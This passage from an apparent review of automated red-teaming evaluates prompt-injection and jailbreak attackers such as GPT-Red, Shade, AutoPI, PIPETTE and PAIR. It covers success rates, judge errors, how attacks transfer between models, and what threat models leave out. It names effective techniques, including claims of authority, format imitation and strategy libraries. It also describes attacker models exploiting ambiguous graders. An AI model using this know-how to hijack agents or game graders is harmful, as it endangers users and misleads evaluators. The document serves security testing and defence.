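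The first and last rows differ so much because they measure different things. The 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts, is an average over every direct injection GPT-Red tried, so weak attempts count as much as strong ones. GPT-5.6 had also been trained on many of GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI reports the last row as robustness of between 50% and 89%.

The held-out tests use indirect injections, and OpenAI deliberately made them hard. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also reserved whole datasets and the entire domain of agentic coding for testing. Some of the remaining failures are grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score. The held-out results are more useful than the 0.05% for deciding whether to give an agent access to a mailbox, because a serious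 attacker would use the most effective attacks and target the areas where the model was trained least.

The under-4% figure can't be compared directly with GPT-Red's 84% on GPT-5.1 either, because it is an average over attempts and the 84% is a share of scenarios. These tests left out the filters and other safeguards around the deployed product, so attacks should succeed less often against the product. OpenAI also reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

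### Shade and other tools

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that real attackers can't use its capabilities. Shade is a commercial alternative from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the injection contest. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues, whose lead authors work at Gray Swan, describes Shade as a "learned" attacker and cites Anthropic's use of it to evaluate frontier models. "Learned" implies that Gray Swan trained Shade rather than just prompting a model, but the term doesn't specify which targets Shade was trained against or what it was rewarded for. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a low success rate means that the target is robust or that Shade's training prepared it badly for that target.

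Gray Swan also sells defences, so it has a commercial interest in attacks appearing dangerous. Anthropic's system cards are a better source of results, though Anthropic has an interest in its models appearing safe. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt-injection benchmark made by Gray Swan. But in the same card, Anthropic rates the model's overall resistance to malicious attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

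Attack success also depends on the kind of agent being tested. In Gray Swan's contest, people succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer through its screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Some models were more vulnerable when operating a computer than when calling tools, including Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% versus 0.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% versus 8.9%). A single success rate for a model, from Shade or any other attacker, can therefore hide the setting in which the model is most vulnerable.

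Developers who want to run their own tests can use open-source tools such as PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo.

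## What the tests find, what transfers and what they miss

### Repeated attempts

The success rate of any of these tools depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. NIST's hijacking tests showed that some cases are much harder than others, so after a long run of failures the next attempt is less likely than average to work. But an adaptive attacker learns from its failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

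Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured the effect of extra attempts in a benchmark published at the machine-learning conference ICML. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as target in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the replies, while the target started every round afresh. Counting only the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of runs against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over all 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (In the abstract on ICML's website, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

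That rise could come from repeated attempts alone, without any learning. A constant 1% chance of success per round would produce a 14% success rate after 15 rounds, which is close to the Gemini figure. A control experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence of learning. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers that could see their history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and those that couldn't see it succeeded in none of 36.

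In another control, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 runs when the target did not retain earlier rounds and in 17 of 54 when it did. Testing a target without memory is realistic if an attacker can keep opening new sessions, but less so for one long conversation.

The averages also hide opposite weaknesses in Opus and Gemini. In a scenario about protecting a password, attacks succeeded in 30 of 60 runs against Opus, 6 against GPT-5.4 and 3 against Gemini. In a scenario where the attacker forged a change to a reviewer's score, attacks succeeded in 26 of 60 runs against Gemini, 1 against GPT-5.4 and none against Opus.

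A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama agent to resist injections, and TAP then failed against it in all 40 test cases. The true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound, found by solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05 for p. This bound assumes that the 40 cases are a fair sample of what the agent will meet.

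### When the judge is wrong

Chao and colleagues compared six judges before choosing Llama Guard for PAIR. They used 100 prompt-answer pairs, about half of them real jailbreaks, and treated the majority vote of three expert annotators as the correct label.

| Judge | Agreement with annotators | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 trojan-detection contest | 81% | 11% | 30% |
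| GCG's rule-based check | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and 10 succeed. At these error rates, Llama Guard would catch 5.3 of the successes on average and wrongly flag 6.3 of the 90 failures, so more than half of its flags would be false. The reported success rate would be 11.6%, which is close to the true 10% only because the missed successes and false flags nearly cancel out. The reported rate would be 30% if 50 of the 100 attempts had succeeded, and 7% if none had.

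A judge's error rates also depend on the answers it grades. PAIR sent Claude 2.1 up to 90 prompts for each of 100 behaviours, and Llama Guard flagged none of the answers. A 7% false-positive rate would have produced hundreds of flags. Presumably Llama Guard classifies plain refusals easily and makes most of its mistakes on borderline answers. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's errors on answers from the target model.

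Agents can be easier to judge, because a program can check their tool calls. An attack meant to trigger a payment succeeds only if the agent makes the payment, regardless of what it tells the user. The AgentDojo benchmark does this kind of check with a program that inspects the simulated environment after each attack.

Jain and colleagues note that their automated checks, which apply rules literally, can miss a secret that the target reveals while refusing, and can count approval of repaired code as approval of the dangerous original.

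Attackers in training also find such gaps. Wallace and colleagues describe a target whose instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader would count the Chinese characters as a violation. They call ambiguous cases like this a common trick of their attackers. Another attacker asked for data nested 50 levels deep, so that the target would lose track of its brackets and break a rule about valid formatting. That would be a real failure, but it wouldn't give an outsider control of anything. A success rate for direct injections can include both ambiguous violations and formatting failures like this one.

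### How many ways in

An attacker can score highly with one trick, as the Gopher attacker did with its "invisible" questions. *AutoPI* cites an example from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system. A search that only explored new attacks succeeded slightly less often than one that only refined existing attacks (40.0% against 45.5%), but it found more distinct vulnerabilities (81 against 24).

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many targets to avoid this kind of narrowing. If the targets resist different kinds of attack, no single attack earns a reward against all of them, so the attacker has to probe each target for its own weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks are highly diverse, but they judged this by reading the attacks and give no count.

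AutoPI measures coverage by counting techniques from a published taxonomy, which sorts injections by how the text is constructed, such as claiming authority, imitating the conversation's formatting or switching language. The version it uses has 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, an attacker model writes one injection per sub-technique and then reworks the failures using a judge's feedback. Claude Opus 5.5 then labels the successful injections in three separate calls, without being told which attacker wrote them. A technique normally counts if at least two of the three calls identify it.

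The table gives results on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Climbing the Hill uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker against increasingly robust targets.

| Attacker | Techniques that worked, out of 34 | Scenarios broken at equal computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 42.9% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, refining one standard attack | 20 | 68.2% |

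Climbing the Hill broke the most scenarios but was among the narrowest attackers, with over 99% of its successes involving a claim of authority. AutoPI has an advantage on coverage because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that is used to measure coverage. When 98 successes from each attacker are compared, its lead over PIMiner shrinks to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. PIMiner leads across all scenarios on one measure of diversity that doesn't use the taxonomy. The evidence for a tradeoff between success and coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of AutoPI's lead.

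A target can look safer than it is when an automated attacker misses a technique. In Google DeepMind's tests, which *AutoPI* also cites, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique that imitates the conversation's structure. The general attacker had evidently not fully explored that technique.

Repetition also matters because developers train agents on the attacks they find. He et al. collected attacks with RL-Hammer and PISmith, trained two small agents on each collection, and tested them on 40 tasks with three kinds of attack not used in training. The results below are for the most successful of these three attacks.

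| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised learning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 8B, supervised learning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith supplied more attacks for both agents (7,132 against 4,282 for Qwen), yet its agents were easier to hijack in three of the four settings. Three of the four differences are only one or two tasks. The evidence comes mostly from the first row, 19 tasks against 11, and even that difference could be partly chance. The experiment also compares two attackers' data, so it doesn't show that adding attacks to an existing collection does harm.

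*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found, according to *AutoPI*, that adding attacks clustered around two templates to an agent's training made it more vulnerable to an unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

To test whether repetition explained their own result, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of strategies, and a second model rated from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explained a set of unseen attacks. This rating should rise if an attacker keeps discovering relevant strategies. With Qwen as the target, the rating for RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20. The rating for PISmith stalled or declined after the first two of nine measurements.

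PIPETTE therefore gives its attacker an extra reward for novelty:

coverage reward = success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so an unusual attack earns no extra credit if it fails. The rating reached about 0.60 on Qwen, and agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the lowest attack success rates in all four settings, between 2.5% and 20%. PIPETTE also collected more attacks than either rival, which may have helped. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause, or checked the rating model against human judgments.

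### Automated attackers and people

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for adaptive testing. It tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, according to *AutoPI*. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest for human attackers, who were more reliable than the automated methods.

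Later work weakens both conclusions but overturns neither. GPT-Red beat OpenAI's human benchmark, subject to the doubts about that comparison described above. Newer targets are also harder to break. *AutoPI* tested four adaptive attackers on Claude Haiku 5.5. Even with hundreds of attempts at each scenario, none broke more than 6 of 97, compared with 4 for a single standard attack sent once.

But the strength of the attacker matters as much as the defence. Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign at least 95% of the time, while He and colleagues, using the same kind of genetic search, broke it in only 12.5% of cases. The second team's attacker was a model with 4 billion parameters, and it succeeded in only 17.5% of cases even when the agent had no defence. The Haiku tests also relied mostly on small or mid-sized open models as attackers, so they are good evidence that Haiku resists cheap attackers,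 but weaker evidence that it would resist one with a frontier model and a large budget.

### What transfers

Sending an existing attack unchanged to a new target gives very different results from letting the attacker adapt to that target.

Chao and colleagues tested the first kind of transfer with jailbreaks that had worked on GPT-4 or Vicuna. Each figure is the share of these jailbreaks that also worked on a new target.

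| New target | PAIR, from GPT-4 | PAIR, from Vicuna | GCG, from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 71% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Gemini Pro | 44% | 25% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | – | 27% | 4% |
| Llama-2 | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Claude models and Llama-2 had also resisted PAIR's direct attacks, so the bottom rows mostly reflect how robust those models were. Jailbreaks found on GPT-4 worked on GPT-3.5 65% of the time, although PAIR succeeded on only 51% of behaviours when it attacked GPT-3.5 directly. The transferred set contains only prompts that had worked on GPT-4, so it leaves out the behaviours on which PAIR had failed against GPT-4.

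Attacks also transfer better in one direction than the other. They moved more easily from GPT-4 to Vicuna than from Vicuna to GPT-4, and Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. They replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times against each of three targets. Sequences developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but those developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Overall, 11.8% of trials on a different target succeeded. Only 67.2% succeeded on the original target, so some of the failures on other targets reflect randomness in the target's replies.

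Wallace and colleagues ran a similar test with an early version of GPT-Red, which they trained against nine fixed targets. They replayed the attacks it found for each target on the other eight, and many did not transfer well. This is a good sign about GPT-Red, because it had tailored its attacks to each target instead of relying on one that worked everywhere. It also means that developers need more than the attacks found against one model to test another well.

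Public contests have produced attacks that transfer more widely. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest run with Gray Swan, in which people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. The researchers report high transfer across models and tasks, but they measured it with a selection of the most effective attacks. Such collections also become less effective over time. For example, the human attacks from Gray Swan's later contest no longer worked on GPT-5.6.

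An attacker can remain effective after its individual attacks stop working, depending on how it was trained. Wang and colleagues say that attackers trained by reinforcement learning, such as RL-Hammer, often do poorly against new targets. Training against a wider range of targets seems to help. The attacker in Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B on its first attempt, though it had trained on neither the benchmark nor the model. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, however, it broke only 5 of 97 scenarios with 100 attempts at each.

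Written strategies can also transfer from one attacker to another. Wang and colleagues gave PIMiner's library to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o mini as the target. PAIR's success rate rose from 14% to 52%, although neither model was used to build the library. The library also helped the other attacker models they tried. But GPT-4o mini is an easy target, so these results are weak evidence that the strategies would help against a robust one.

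### What the threat model leaves out

A test can only find attacks that its threat model allows. In GPT-Red's training, the program usually chooses where the attack goes, and AutoPI leaves that choice to the benchmark. Neither looks for the best place to plant an injection or the best moment for the agent to read it. A real attacker may find that an injection that fails in an email works in a calendar invitation.

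Most tests also use simulated tools. In IPIArena, a language model writes the tools' responses. Jain and colleagues ran their main tests without any tools and judged only what the target wrote. A simulation can miss the permission errors, confirmation screens and odd file formats of a real system, any of which could stop an attack or make a new one possible.

Other choices make attacks look more effective than they would be in practice. AutoPI's attacker knows the user's exact request and can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing. GPT-Red's tests leave out the filters around the deployed product. *AutoPI* also replayed successful injections against three defences that control what an agent may do, and between 2.6% and 8.3% still worked. The attacker could not adapt to the defences, so the true risk is probably higher. The defences also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary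 tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

Automated attackers can miss weaknesses too. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker model may refuse to write some kinds of attack that a human tester would write. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on image attacks, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. If it finds few weaknesses in those areas, its limited training may be the reason.
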